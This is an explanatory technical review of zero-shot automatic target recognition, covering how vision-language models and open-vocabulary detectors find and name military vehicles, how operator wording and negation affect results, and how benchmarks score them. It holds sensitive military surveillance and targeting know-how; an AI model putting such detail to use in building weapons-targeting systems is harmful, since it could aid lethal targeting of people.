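# Zero-shot automatic target recognition: how the pipelines work and how far they can be relied on in navigation and surveillance

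## What target recognition is, and what "zero-shot" claims

Automatic target recognition (ATR) uses software to find objects of interest in sensor data and classify them by type. The data are usually images from a video camera, thermal camera or radar. The objects are often military vehicles, but similar methods are used for aircraft, landmarks or obstacles on a railway line. In zero-shot ATR, the user asks for an object that the system has no labelled training examples of, and the system relies on models trained on very large collections of images and text from the web.

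*An Overview of Automatic Target Recognition* (Dudgeon and Lacoss, 1993) describes the basic problem as finding targets among clutter with an imperfect sensor. Clutter is anything real in the scene that is not a target, such as trees, buildings and other vehicles. What counts as clutter depends on the task. A parked lorry is clutter to an analyst searching for tanks, but an obstacle to a vehicle driving past it.

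In navigation, a vehicle or aircraft finds its way by recognising landmarks and obstacles, often with only seconds to react. In surveillance, a sensor watches an area for hours or days and reports what appears or changes. In *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks*, Ratches (2011) thought that long-term surveillance was a good first application for less sophisticated systems, because just knowing that something has changed is useful there. He also distinguished fully automatic recognition from "aided" recognition, in which the software marks the image and a person makes the final decision.

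Target recognition has several levels of detail. Detection separates a possible target from the background. Beyond detection, Ratches distinguished classification (tracked or wheeled), recognition (truck or tank) and identification (an M1 tank or a T-72). Other writers use these words differently, as Dudgeon and Lacoss complained, so it helps to check which level a reported score refers to. A system that labels a T-72 as an M1 has correctly detected a vehicle and recognized it as a tank, but has misidentified it.

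### From trained ears to fixed lists

Early target recognition relied on radar operators, who listened to a moving target's echo as a tone in their headphones. In *Operator Proficiency in Interpreting Ground Surveillance Radar Signals (AN/TPS-33)*, Kraemer, Easley and colleagues played recorded signals to 43 US Army operators. The operators averaged 52.4% correct when choosing between tracked and wheeled vehicles, about what guessing would give, according to Miller, Easley and colleagues (1962) in *An Investigation of Training to Discriminate Between the Tracked and Wheeled Vehicle*. They tended to call slow vehicles tracked and fast ones wheeled, whatever the vehicle was. Ten junior officers with no experience of radar signals reached 61% after one day of training and 70% after two.

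Software replaced listening by ear with comparison to stored examples. In the pattern-recognition systems that Dudgeon and Lacoss surveyed, the program reduces each candidate object to a set of measurements and picks the best match from a database. Neural networks, which learn from labelled examples, could choose the measurements, but the classifier could still choose only from a fixed list of answers. *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* (Novak, Owirka and colleagues, 1997) describes a system in which algorithms searched each image for candidates and human analysts still reviewed the results.

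The lists of target classes were short. Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme for analysing drone footage, began with the goal of detecting "38 classes of objects", according to Live Science's *Google Wants to Make Military Spy Drones Even Smarter*. Much radar research has relied on MSTAR, a public collection of radar images. The version tabulated in *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) has ten vehicle types, one of them a bulldozer, plus a geometric test object. It uses one physical specimen of each type, with training images taken at a radar angle of 17 degrees and test images at 15. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) notes that many algorithms have reached peak performance in common settings such as classification among ten types. A high score on the MSTAR split mainly shows that a classifier can recognise the same vehicle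 from almost the same angle.

A conventional classifier must choose one of the classes it was trained on, so it fails when a new vehicle appears, as *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) explains. Suppose it was trained on three types of armoured vehicle and the sensor picks up a fourth. The classifier might give the three types confidence scores of 0.81, 0.14 and 0.05. The scores always sum to one, even when none of the types is correct, and the 0.81 looks like a confident identification. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of work on radar images, treats such encounters as inevitable in deployment.

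Traditionally, recognising a new vehicle requires collecting images of it, labelling them and training the system again. Civilian systems that recognise car models need the same work whenever a new car is released. Chang and Chen (2025), in *Zero-Shot Vehicle Model Recognition via Text-Based Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, avoided this work by adding a written description of each new car to a database. One model turns the image into a list of attributes, a search retrieves the matching entries, and a language model infers the make and model. They report an improvement of nearly 20% over CLIP, a widely used model that scores how well an image and a text match.

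### New objects and new surroundings

"Novel" can refer to the object or to the conditions in which a sensor records it. A novel class is an object type absent from the labels on which the detector was trained. An unknown domain is a setting, weather condition, viewpoint or sensor unlike those in the training data. The two vary independently. Take a detector trained on daylight video of cars and lorries on motorways:

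| | Familiar domain | Unknown domain |
|---|---|---|
| **Known class** | A lorry on a motorway by day | A lorry in a thermal image of a desert at night |
| **Novel class** | A tracked armoured carrier on a motorway by day | A tracked armoured carrier in a thermal image of a desert at night |

The carrier on the motorway is clearly visible, but the detector has no label for it. The detector does have a label for the lorry in the desert, but the cues it needs to recognise the lorry may be missing. In thermal images, as Dudgeon and Lacoss noted, a vehicle can be hotter or colder than its background, so the contrast that marks its outline can reverse, and adding labels does not fix that. Developers can narrow the problem by stating the conditions in which a system is meant to work (its operational design domain), but they cannot stop new types of object from appearing in those conditions.

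Tests often introduce new surroundings and unfamiliar objects at the same time. *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues, 2025) used 200 synthetic desert images containing five general vehicle classes and three military ones. The general classes mainly test the new terrain, while the military classes test the terrain and the unfamiliar object together. The published table gives one accuracy figure per model and method for all eight classes combined, so a reader cannot work out how much each kind of novelty reduced accuracy.

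### Four terms that are easy to confuse

*Recent Advances in Zero-shot Recognition* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2017) defines zero-shot recognition as identifying new categories without training on any labelled examples of them. The system instead uses a description that links the new category to things it can already recognise. In the paper's example, a person who has never seen a penguin can still pick one out after being told that it is a "flightless bird" living in Antarctica.

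*Open-vocabulary* describes a detector's interface, in which the user supplies words at run time and the detector draws boxes around whatever matches them. If the user types "car" and the training labels included cars, the detector is still open-vocabulary, but the task is not zero-shot.

In *open-set recognition*, the system must recognise the known classes and reject everything else as unknown. In *open-world recognition*, which *MVT* (2025) describes in its account of remote-sensing methods, the system also learns the unknown objects as new classes once someone has labelled them, without retraining from scratch.

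Researchers use terms such as "open-world" and "open-set" loosely, even within a single paper. Ranasinghe and colleagues call YOLO-World "open-world", although it is an open-vocabulary detector that works from keywords. They use "open-set" for asking a vision-language model to name an object without a list of options, and "closed-set" for asking it to choose from a list. "Free naming" and "list naming" are clearer labels for these two tasks. Neither task by itself requires the model to reject anything.

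Fu and colleagues point out that in realistic conditions an object may belong to a class seen in training, an unseen class that somebody has described, or an unseen class that nobody has thought of. Zero-shot recognition helps with described classes but not with a vehicle nobody anticipated, which might be what a surveillance operator most wants to know about. Li and Liu (2023), in *Zero-Knowledge Zero-Shot Learning for Novel Visual Category Discovery*, criticise zero-shot methods for needing descriptions of the new classes in advance, and open-set methods for lumping all unknown objects into one group.

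### Matching pictures with words

To compare an image with a description, a model such as CLIP turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers. Training pulls the embeddings of matching images and texts towards each other. The usual measure of agreement is cosine similarity, which depends on the directions of the two lists and ignores their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator multiplies their lengths. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means no relation and −1 means opposite directions.

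Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Let an image crop (the part of the image inside one detected box) have the embedding (2, 1, 2), and let the words "tank", "lorry" and "boat" have (1, 2, 2), (2, −2, 1) and (2, 1, −2). Each of these vectors has length 3. For "tank", the products sum to 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, so the similarity is 8/(3 × 3), or 0.89. "Lorry" gets 4/9, or 0.44, and "boat" gets 1/9, or 0.11, so the system labels the crop "tank".

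Suppose the next crop shows a shed, with the embedding (−2, 2, 1). It scores 0.44 for "tank", −0.78 for "lorry" and −0.44 for "boat". "Tank" scores highest again, though the match is poor. Replacing a fixed list with words therefore leaves the old problem in place. Some word always scores highest, so the system needs a separate rule for rejecting weak matches.

### Why "zero-shot" does not mean "never seen"

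A class can be missing from a detector's labels and still be common in the data used to train a larger model. Tanks are the obvious case, because photographs of well-known tanks, with their names nearby, are common on the web. Ranasinghe and colleagues found that YOLO-World failed to label a tank correctly, while large vision-language models could often name military vehicles in image crops. A model that names a T-72 may be recalling its training data, which is impressive and useful but doesn't show that the model could handle a vehicle absent from that data.

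*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) provides direct evidence that exposure matters. It compared how often a concept occurred in the training data of CLIP-type models and image generators with how well those models later handled it. The relationship was log-linear, so equal gains in performance required multiplying the number of examples by the same factor each time. If going from 100 to 1,000 images of a vehicle added ten points of accuracy, the next ten points would require 10,000 images. The pattern held when the researchers controlled for similarity between the test and training data, and when the training data was entirely synthetic.

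This is a problem for ATR because users most want zero-shot recognition for rare, new or modified vehicles, which have the fewest photographs online. The 2024 result does not show how far newer and larger models follow the same curve, but it does mean that anyone who interprets a good zero-shot score as generalisation needs further evidence. Fu and colleagues similarly warned in 2017 that an apparent advance in zero-shot recognition might come largely from better pretrained image features.

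Li and Liu take the objection further, arguing that if somebody knows enough about a new class to describe its attributes, images of it must already exist, and a developer could collect them and train in the ordinary way. That seems too strong, because a description could come from a drawing, a specification or a single sighting, none of which supplies a training set. Still, a strict test needs a class that could not have been in the training data. Fu and colleagues give the example of videos of celebrations of Germany's 2014 World Cup win, which did not exist before July 2014. The equivalent for ATR would be a vehicle first shown in public after the model's training data was collected.

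### Scoring a detector

A detector produces boxes, each with a label and a confidence value. To decide whether a box has found its target, evaluators compare it with a box drawn by a person, using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels, one shifted sideways by 2 pixels, share 80 pixels out of 120, an IoU of 0.67. The same shift on boxes of 4 by 4 pixels gives 8 out of 24, or 0.33. Evaluators commonly require an IoU of at least 0.5, so the larger box counts as a hit and the smaller one as a miss. The same error therefore lowers the score more for small or distant objects. Ratches describes a looser military practice, which accepts any report that falls within a set error region around the real target.

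The confidence threshold determines which boxes the system reports. Three ratios then summarise the outcome:

- Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct.
- Recall is the share of real targets that the system found.
- F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low.

Here are invented results for 100 images containing ten targets:

| Confidence threshold | Correct boxes | False alarms | Missed targets | Precision | Recall | F1 |
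|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

Lowering the threshold finds more targets but also produces more false alarms. F1 is highest at the middle setting, but it gives precision and recall equal weight, which may not match a user's priorities. A vehicle that loses little by slowing down might use the threshold in the bottom row to avoid missing an obstacle.

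Average precision summarizes the trade-off in one number, the area under the precision-recall curve. With only these three points, we can estimate it roughly by multiplying each gain in recall by the precision at that point and adding the results: 0.40 × 1.00 + 0.20 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.65. Real evaluations use every confidence value in the output, and many then average the result over all classes.

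Precision also depends on how common targets are. If the same detector runs at a threshold of 0.6 on 100 similar images containing only one target, it will find 0.6 targets on average and still raise about two false alarms, so precision falls from 75% to about 23%. Targets are sparse in most surveillance imagery, which is why field trials also count false alarms per unit of area or time.

### The chain of steps

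A full zero-shot pipeline has six steps:

1. *Description.* An operator states in words, or by some other means, what to look for.
2. *Candidate boxes.* A detector marks the places where an object might be.
3. *Names.* A vision-language model assigns a type to each crop.
4. *Rejection of unknowns.* The system withholds a name when none fits well enough.
5. *Combination over time.* The system merges evidence from successive frames.
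6. *Decision.* A person or a control system acts on the result, or does not.

Ranasinghe and colleagues built and tested the middle of this chain, using YOLO-World to draw the boxes and a larger model to name the object in each crop. This two-stage design is old. Dudgeon and Lacoss described a first stage that discards most of the image with little computation and a second that uses more computation to examine the rest.

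The two-stage design has always had a weakness, which is that the second stage never receives what the first one discards. If a detector boxes 90% of the targets and the naming model gets 70% of those right, the pipeline correctly names 63% of all targets in a single frame. A report that gives only the 70% omits every target the detector missed.

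## How an operator describes the target

The operator usually starts by typing a description. *Finding Novel Targets on the Fly*, an article from Draper, an engineering laboratory in Massachusetts, gives an example from a trial on unexploded ordnance. The typed text described a 155 mm artillery shell as bullet-shaped and olive to brown, with yellow markings.

A text encoder, the part of a vision-language model that processes words, turns this description into a list of numbers called an embedding. A conventional detector also has a list of numbers for each class, which it learned from labelled images and compares with the contents of each box. An open-vocabulary detector uses the embedding of the description instead. The rest of the detector stays the same, so adding a class takes seconds. But the detector has no information about the target except what the embedding contains, so a poor description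 leaves the class poorly defined.

### Text, example images or both

Operators can also define a class with pictures. Kaul, Xie and Zisserman (2023), in *Multi-Modal Classifiers for Open-Vocabulary Object Detection*, built a detector that accepts text, example images or both. For text, they asked a language model questions such as "What does a dalmatian look like?", collected ten answers per class, encoded each one and took the average:

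w_text = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e₁₀) / 10

For images, an encoder turns each example into an embedding, and a small trained network merges these into a single vector, w_image. To use both, the system scales the two vectors to length 1 and adds them:

w_both = w_text / |w_text| + w_image / |w_image|

Without the scaling, whichever vector happened to be longer would dominate the sum.

Kaul and colleagues tested the detector on rare classes in LVIS, a public image collection, after removing the boxes for those classes from the training data. Average precision (out of 100) was 25.8 with text descriptions, 23.8 with five example images and 27.3 with both. An earlier detector that used only the class name scored 24.6, so the longer descriptions helped a little. These scores come from versions that also trained on whole images labelled with class names, including some of the rare classes, so they are not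 strictly zero-shot. Without that extra data, the detector scored 19.3 with text and 18.3 with images.

The gap between text and images can be much larger in overhead imagery. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Open Vocabulary*, compared the options using a single detector and up to 32 example objects per class. The table gives average precision at an IoU of 0.5:

| Test images | Text | 32 examples | Both |
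|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects, similar to the training data | 81.3 | 76.2 | 83.6 |
| Military vehicles | 1.0 | 22.0 | 19.5 |
| Military aircraft | 4.6 | 11.2 | 6.7 |
| Naval ships | 8.0 | 14.7 | 7.0 |

Text descriptions worked well for common objects and badly for military ones, partly because the military class names overlap. The vehicle collection uses "small military vehicles", "large military vehicles" and "armored fighting vehicles", but an armoured fighting vehicle is often large. Only the people who labelled the images know how they separated the classes. Example images show the detector how they did this, which the names don't, and adding the names to the images lowered all three military scores.

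The 1.0 for military vehicles overstates the weakness of text, however. Grounding DINO, the open-vocabulary detector that Yang and colleagues built on, scored 10.4 on the same images with text alone. The 22.0 with example images is roughly double that, but still poor.

Images also have practical drawbacks. The detector does worst when the operator has only one photograph. On the common objects, it scored 65.5 with one example, 73.6 with four and 76.4 with eight, after which more examples made little difference. The examples may also miss some of the ways a target can look. In one scene, the detector found helicopters from text but missed some of them when given only images. Using labelled examples is also not zero-shot recognition in the strict sense, even though nobody retrains the model.

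Draper's researchers chose to work with text alone. In *An Iterative Feedback Mechanism for Improving Natural Language Class Descriptions*, Kim, Karker and colleagues (2025) argue that a user in the field can seldom get a picture of a new target quickly but can easily edit a written description. For example, if someone rolls down the target vehicle's windows, the user can update the description.

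### Descriptions that fit the wrong objects

A soldier who types "tank" may not mean water tanks, propane tanks, fish tanks or tank tops, but Kim and colleagues list all of these as possible false alarms. The encoder produces the same embedding for the word whichever meaning the soldier has in mind. Kaul and colleagues give the example of "nail", which can mean part of a finger or a piece of metal.

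A longer description can clarify the intended meaning but may still fit several classes. "A tracked armoured vehicle with a turret and a long gun" rules out a water tank but not self-propelled artillery. The user has to know which similar-looking objects might be in the area and mention a visible feature that distinguishes the target from them.

Rewording a description can also change its meaning. Thakur and Singhal (2026), in *LexiDet-OVD*, sort descriptions into three kinds. "Bicycle" and "bike" are equivalent. "Bicycle on the road" is conditional, because whether it applies depends on the image. "Vehicle" is broad, so a detector that boxes a bus in response is correct. When they used broad terms but counted only the narrower class as correct, the average precision of OWLv2, one of the four detectors they tested, fell from 78.7 to 29.9. Most of that drop probably reflects the broader request,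 but an operator who wanted only bicycles would still have to sort them from buses and other vehicles.

Two words with nearly the same meaning can also differ in how often they appeared in training. Yang and colleagues describe a test collection that used the label "boat", whereas the large training collections mostly used "ship". Their detector confused boats with airliners when given the word "boat", but example images fixed the error.

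Draper's tool is meant to catch some of these problems before a mission. If the user enters several targets, such as "passenger plane" and "military jet", it ranks every pair by the cosine similarity of their descriptions. A high similarity suggests that the detector may confuse the two, so the user should add a feature that only one of them has. The tool compares only the classes that the user entered, so it gives no warning about water tanks unless they are among them.

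### Why typing "not" is unreliable

Many vision-language models handle negation badly, so typing "tank, but not a water tank" may not exclude water tanks. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) tested models on picking the correct caption for an image from four options, where guessing would score 25%. On one image collection, CLIP scored 82% when the correct caption stated what was present and 3% when it stated what was absent.

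A score so far below chance points to a systematic error. Given a picture of a dog, the model tends to favour the caption "this image does not include a dog", because it mentions a dog and the "not" has almost no effect. The researchers found that such models give "a dog" and "no dog" nearly the same embedding. Versions of CLIP up to about seven times the size of the smallest did no better.

Detectors also mishandle negation. In *What "Not" to Detect* (Kang, Lim and colleagues, 2025), standard models returned identical boxes for "person with skateboard" and "person without skateboard". On a set of negated descriptions, Grounding DINO had a false positive rate of 63.2%. Its average precision fell from 54.0 to 36.8 under a stricter score that removes overlapping boxes given for both a phrase and its opposite.

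Kang and colleagues identify two causes. The first is that negation words are rare in the training text, making up only about 0.08% of LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned web images. The second is that the encoder breaks text into pieces in a way that separates "not" from the word it modifies, which leaves "not" with little influence. Kang and colleagues rejoined the pieces, gave the negation word double weight, and trained a small add-on to the model with 91,110 new captions containing negations. The false positive rate fell to 44.1%, which is still too high for an operator to rely on the word "without".

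Models that answer questions in words may eventually handle negation better. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 of them on 7,379 two-choice questions and found that they performed substantially worse when the questions contained a negation. As models got larger, performance first fell and then rose, so the largest current models may have overcome much of the problem. That wouldn't automatically help a detector such as Grounding DINO, which encodes text with BERT, a much older language model.

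### Subtracting a concept

Draper's tool avoids the problem by doing the negation with arithmetic. The user names the unwanted concepts separately, and the tool averages their embeddings and subtracts 0.3 times that average from the embedding of the target:

new class = d − 0.3 × n

Here d is the original description and n is the average of the unwanted concepts. Embeddings in this system have 512 numbers, but this invented example uses two to show the effect. A crop of a fighter jet, the intended target, has the embedding (1, 0), and a crop of an airliner has (0, 1). The description "a jet plane" has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), which gives a cosine similarity of 0.60 with the fighter and 0.80 with the airliner, so the detector ranks the wrong aircraft higher.

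Suppose the user now rejects "passenger windows", whose embedding is (0, 1). Subtracting 0.3 times this embedding changes the class from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.6, 0.5), which has a length of about 0.78. Its similarity is now 0.6/0.78, or 0.77, with the fighter and 0.64 with the airliner, so their order has reversed, as the user wanted.

This worked because "passenger windows" pointed in exactly the same direction as the airliner. Suppose the encoder had instead placed the phrase at (0.8, 0.6), perhaps because the phrase appeared in captions of all kinds of aircraft. The new class would be (0.36, 0.62). Its similarity to the fighter would fall to 0.50 and its similarity to the airliner would rise to 0.86, so a sensible correction would have made the class worse. The user sees only the phrase, so they cannot tell which case applies.

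### The Draper experiments

Kim and colleagues tested the tool with six users and one target, fighter jets. The test set had 75 images: 15 with fighter jets, 50 with airplanes and 10 with jet planes. The images showed 41 fighters and 116 other aircraft in total. The researchers scored the detector on all 75 images, so boxing an airliner as a fighter counted against it. Every experiment started from the description "a jet plane" and ran for three rounds.

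In the first experiment, users added features that distinguish a fighter, such as "sharp-pointed nose head". In the second, they subtracted features of other aircraft, such as "airline company logo". The third combined the two. In the fourth, the tool used a method called SpLiCE to break the embedding down into related concepts, showed the user the ten most relevant, and let the user deselect any that seemed irrelevant. The fifth combined all of these. The table shows the average change from the starting score, using the detector built by Kaul and colleagues:

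| What the users did | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added distinguishing features | −0.7% | −3.4% | −6.7% |
| Subtracted irrelevant features | +0.7% | +3.6% | −8.7% |
| Added and subtracted features | +2.0% | +2.7% | −3.4% |
| Deselected irrelevant concepts | +12.8% | +17.4% | +16.8% |
| All of the above | +13.4% | +14.8% | +13.4% |

These are relative changes to a low starting score, a mean average precision of 0.149. The best result in the table, +17.4%, corresponds to 0.175.

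Adding features lowered the average in every round, although at least one user's addition beat the original description each time. Both phrases quoted above made detection worse, even though fighters do have sharper noses than airliners and do not carry airline logos. In the fifth experiment, nearly all of the benefit came from deselecting concepts. Adding the users' own words increased that benefit by 0.6 percentage points in the first round and reduced it in the other two.

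Why deselection helped so much is unclear. In the first round, users removed words such as "another", "seen", "than" and "reminds", and kept "jet" and "aircraft", which both fit many airliners as well as fighters. The gain may therefore have come from a cleaner embedding for aircraft in general. Some of the removed words came back in the next round and users removed them again, which Kim and colleagues suspect weakened the original embedding. In the two-dimensional example, subtracting (0, 1) three times would take the second number from 0.8 to −0.1. Any feature in that direction would then lower an image's match with the class, including features that fighters share with airliners.

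A second detector, YOLO-World, made no correct detections among the distracting aircraft, and the feedback did not help. Better wording can apparently help only if the detector already responds to the target.

The results from six users show that a reasonable description can backfire, but six is too few to estimate how often. The evidence on deselection is weaker than six users would suggest, because all of them made the same choices and got the same scores, so the experiment amounts to a single run. The error bars reported for the other experiments cover differences between users, not between images. With only 15 images of fighters, a few boxes could account for much of the change.

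The study also tested only one target class, so it does not show whether deselection would help with tanks or ships. The researchers describe their weights as arbitrary and call for tests with more users and object types. The starting description, "a jet plane", is also a problem because it names one of the distractor classes. The study did not test the simplest correction, replacing that phrase with "a fighter jet".

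### Errors that the user cannot see

An operator who describes a target accurately can still miss it by choosing the wrong synonym. Thakur and Singhal gave four detectors several equivalent names for each of 30 classes, using only images that contained the class. They measured the difference in average precision between the best and worst wording, and averaged it over the classes. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, the gap was 23.4 points for Grounding DINO and 5.3 for OWLv2. On LVIS, it was 29.9 and 5.1. A high average score did not guarantee a small gap. Grounding DINO and a newer version of YOLO-World had almost the same average on COCO, but YOLO-World's gap was only 6.6 points.

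Nobody knows in advance which wording will work best, so the best wording is a demanding standard for comparison. Even against the average wording, the worst one lowered Grounding DINO's score by about 15 points on COCO and 17 on LVIS, a large loss for a change that most users would consider trivial.

In one example, the detector OWL-ViT drew the same box around a person at a food truck for both "person" and "human", but with a confidence of 0.199 for "person" and 0.087 for "human". With a threshold of 0.10, a user who typed "person" would see the box, and a user who typed "human" would not. A user can notice a false alarm on the screen, for example when the "tanks" are water tanks, but nothing on the screen shows that a target was missed because of the wording.

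Deka, Sethi and Ali (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Vision-Language Grounding*, found a related effect in a system that had to pick one box per image. It picked different boxes for "a person" and "a human" in 17% of 263 images. That figure overstates the errors, because the images had seven candidate people on average, so either choice could be correct. The change of box would matter more to an operator looking for one particular person.

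Running the detector with several wordings and combining the results is a partial remedy. Deka and colleagues report that averaging did not improve their results, but their six descriptions included "a woman" and "a boy with a hat", which are not synonyms for "a person". When Thakur and Singhal combined only equivalent wordings, one way of combining them raised Grounding DINO's score on LVIS by 5.0 points over the average single wording and lowered OWLv2's by 2.4 points. The detector also has to process the image once for each wording, and a fast-moving vehicle may not have time for that.

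Thakur and Singhal conclude that the language interface is part of the detection system, and the Draper results support this. A published accuracy figure applies to a detector combined with the wording used to test it. An operator who replaces "tank" with "armoured vehicle" in the field has changed the system, possibly into one that nobody has tested, and the screen will not show that it has changed.

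## How candidate objects are found in an image

Once the detector has an embedding for the target, it searches the image for places that match and outputs a set of boxes with scores.

### From a word list to scored boxes

YOLO-World, the detector used by Ranasinghe and colleagues, works in roughly five steps:

1. *Encode the words.* YOLO-World does this in advance with CLIP's text encoder and stores the results, as *Ref-YOLO-World* (2026) describes.
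2. *Extract image features.* A neural network converts the image into grids of features at several scales, using the word embeddings to help combine them.
3. *Propose boxes.* At each point on the grids, the network predicts a box and an embedding for its contents.
4. *Score the boxes.* The detector compares every box embedding with every word embedding.
5. *Filter the results.* It discards boxes that score below a threshold. Where several boxes with the same label overlap heavily, it keeps only the one with the highest score.

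*YOLOE* (2025), which describes a later detector from the same family, writes the fourth step as a single multiplication:

scores = O × Pᵀ

O has one row for each of N points in the image, and P has one row for each of C words. The result is a table of N × C scores. With 8,400 points and 80 words, the table holds 672,000 scores, almost all of them for patches of background.

The last step can remove real targets. A tank may score too low, or two lorries parked side by side may overlap so much in the image that the filter removes one as a duplicate. The naming model receives only objects with boxes, so the pipeline can identify a removed target only if the detector finds it in a later frame.

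### Keeping boxes regardless of class

Ranasinghe and colleagues found that class names worked well as keywords mainly for objects and scenes like those in the detector's training data. One alternative was to ask a vision-language model what was in the scene and use its answers as keywords. The model named some objects missing from the original list but overlooked objects that were small relative to the image. The detector also gave the new keywords very low confidence scores.

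However, the detector could often draw a box around a novel object even when the keyword was only roughly right, or wrong. Its confidence in these boxes was below 0.1 and sometimes below 0.01, so a normal threshold would have discarded them. The researchers therefore prompted YOLO-World with the single word "vehicle", kept the boxes regardless of class, and used a vision-language model to name the objects. They call this "binary detection", because the detector either boxes an object or misses it.

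Low scores make it hard to choose a threshold. Suppose a car scores 0.82, a tank 0.03, a boulder 0.02 and an unfamiliar armoured carrier 0.006. A threshold of 0.25 keeps only the car. A threshold of 0.025 adds the tank and excludes the boulder, but it still misses the carrier, and nobody could pick that value without seeing the scores. A threshold of 0.005 keeps all four, plus anything else in the background that scores above it.

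Ranasinghe and colleagues also found that changing the keywords changed the confidence scores for the same image, so a threshold chosen for one word list may not suit another. Using one fixed keyword removes that problem but does not raise the scores of novel objects. The naming model could reject the boulder, and the researchers show it removing a false alarm in one example. But every extra box requires another query to a large model, and they acknowledge that such models are hard to use in real time.

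The evidence for this stage consists of example images, in which the keyword "vehicle" locates objects such as a tank and a tractor about as well as a list of keywords does. The researchers do not report the detector's recall or threshold, so readers can't tell what share of vehicles the full pipeline would find. An operator looking for a bridge or an artillery shell would need a different keyword.

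*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, a European study by Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), comes closest to a measurement. It tested YOLO-World and seven other types of detector on 3,316 video frames from military sites in France and Norway. The vehicles included T-72 tanks, self-propelled howitzers, cars and vans. The footage is not public, so none of the detectors could have been trained on it.

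The researchers merged each detector's labels into two classes, "person" and "vehicle". For most of the detectors, "vehicle" included trains, boats and aeroplanes, so a tank labelled "boat" still counted as a correct detection. Even with this lenient scoring, the best detector, RT-DETR, only approached an average precision of 30%. YOLO-World did better than the other YOLO models, but all the detectors performed poorly on small objects seen from the air.

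Average precision also penalises false alarms, some of which a naming model might remove, so recall may have been better than that figure suggests. Because tanks and cars share a class, the result does not show how much worse the detectors did on tanks. Still, it makes it risky to assume that a general detector will draw a box around nearly every military vehicle, even when it does not have to identify the type.

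### Five detectors on aerial images

*Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (Tsourveloudis, 2026) tested five open-vocabulary detectors on LAE-80C, a set of 3,592 aerial images with 86,558 labelled objects in 80 categories. The images come from four older collections (DIOR, DOTA, FAIR1M and xView) and range from low-altitude drone pictures to satellite images. The detectors had learned mainly from ground-level photographs and received no further training.

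| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWLv2 | 31.3% | 24.7% | 27.6% | 8.5 |
| LLMDet | 44.1% | 7.3% | 12.5% | 3.4 |
| Grounding DINO (best result) | 60.4% | 3.9% | 7.4% | 3.2 |
| YOLOE | 36.7% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 65.3 |
| YOLO-World | 42.1% | 1.5% | 2.8% | 52.1 |

OWLv2 had the best F1, at 27.6%, but it missed three-quarters of the objects and raised about 2.2 false alarms for every correct detection. Tsourveloudis describes this as a 69% false positive rate, meaning that 69% of the reported boxes were wrong (47,058 out of 68,466), not that 69% of background areas triggered a false alarm. The two fastest detectors, which would suit a moving vehicle best, found at most 2% of the objects.

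One explanation is the viewpoint, since a detector trained on ground-level photographs may recognise a car partly by its wheels, which are hidden from a camera directly overhead. Another is that the labels overlap. "Vehicle", "passenger car" and "small car" are separate classes, so a detector can box a car correctly but be marked wrong for labelling it "vehicle". The scores therefore understate how many objects a pipeline would find if it used only the boxes and another model named the objects. The study does not report recall with the labels ignored.

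The scoring method can also raise or lower the results. Instead of using IoU, Tsourveloudis required a box to cover at least 70% of the object, which favours oversized boxes. A 100-by-100-pixel box around a 10-by-10-pixel car would pass, although its IoU is only 0.01. The filtering was stricter, because it removed boxes with a confidence below 0.35 before applying a final threshold of 0.1. If the 0.35 cut-off applied to all five detectors, it may have discarded many well-placed boxes like those Ranasinghe and colleagues saw at very low confidence.

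Performance varied widely between the four collections. LLMDet reached an F1 of 0.53 on DIOR, where the images usually centre on a few objects, but the figure given for FAIR1M, which has crowded scenes and finer categories, was 0.12. These scores appear to be cumulative, with each collection added to the previous ones. If so, the 0.12 also includes the easier DIOR images, and the score on FAIR1M alone was probably lower. A good result on one set of aerial images is weak evidence that a model will do well on another.

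### How the length of the word list matters

A detector can fail because it does not respond to an object or because it cannot choose between similar names. Tsourveloudis tried to separate these causes by running Grounding DINO in three modes:

- *Global.* The detector receives all 80 class names for every image. This tests locating and naming together, with the most opportunity for confusion.
- *Oracle.* It receives only the classes that are present in the image, 3.2 on average. This removes confusion with absent classes, so the score depends more on whether the detector can locate the objects.
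- *Single-category oracle.* It receives the same classes, but one at a time. This shows whether handling several names in one pass weakens the result.

The table below adds two attempts to improve the wording:

| Word list | Precision | Recall | F1 | Objects found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 80 names | 11.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 218 |
| Only classes present, together | 69.7% | 3.1% | 5.9% | 2,650 |
| Only classes present, one at a time | 60.4% | 3.9% | 7.4% | 3,409 |
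| With synonyms added | 62.8% | 2.6% | 5.0% | 2,244 |
| With "Aerial view of" before each name | 92.6% | 2.3% | 4.5% | 2,014 |

Tsourveloudis reports that cutting the list from 80 classes to 3.2 improved Grounding DINO's score fifteenfold, from 0.5% to 7.4%, but the 7.4% came from also running one class at a time. Shortening the list alone raised the score to 5.9%, a twelvefold improvement. The paper does not state whether the scores for the other four detectors came from running one class at a time or all the listed classes together.

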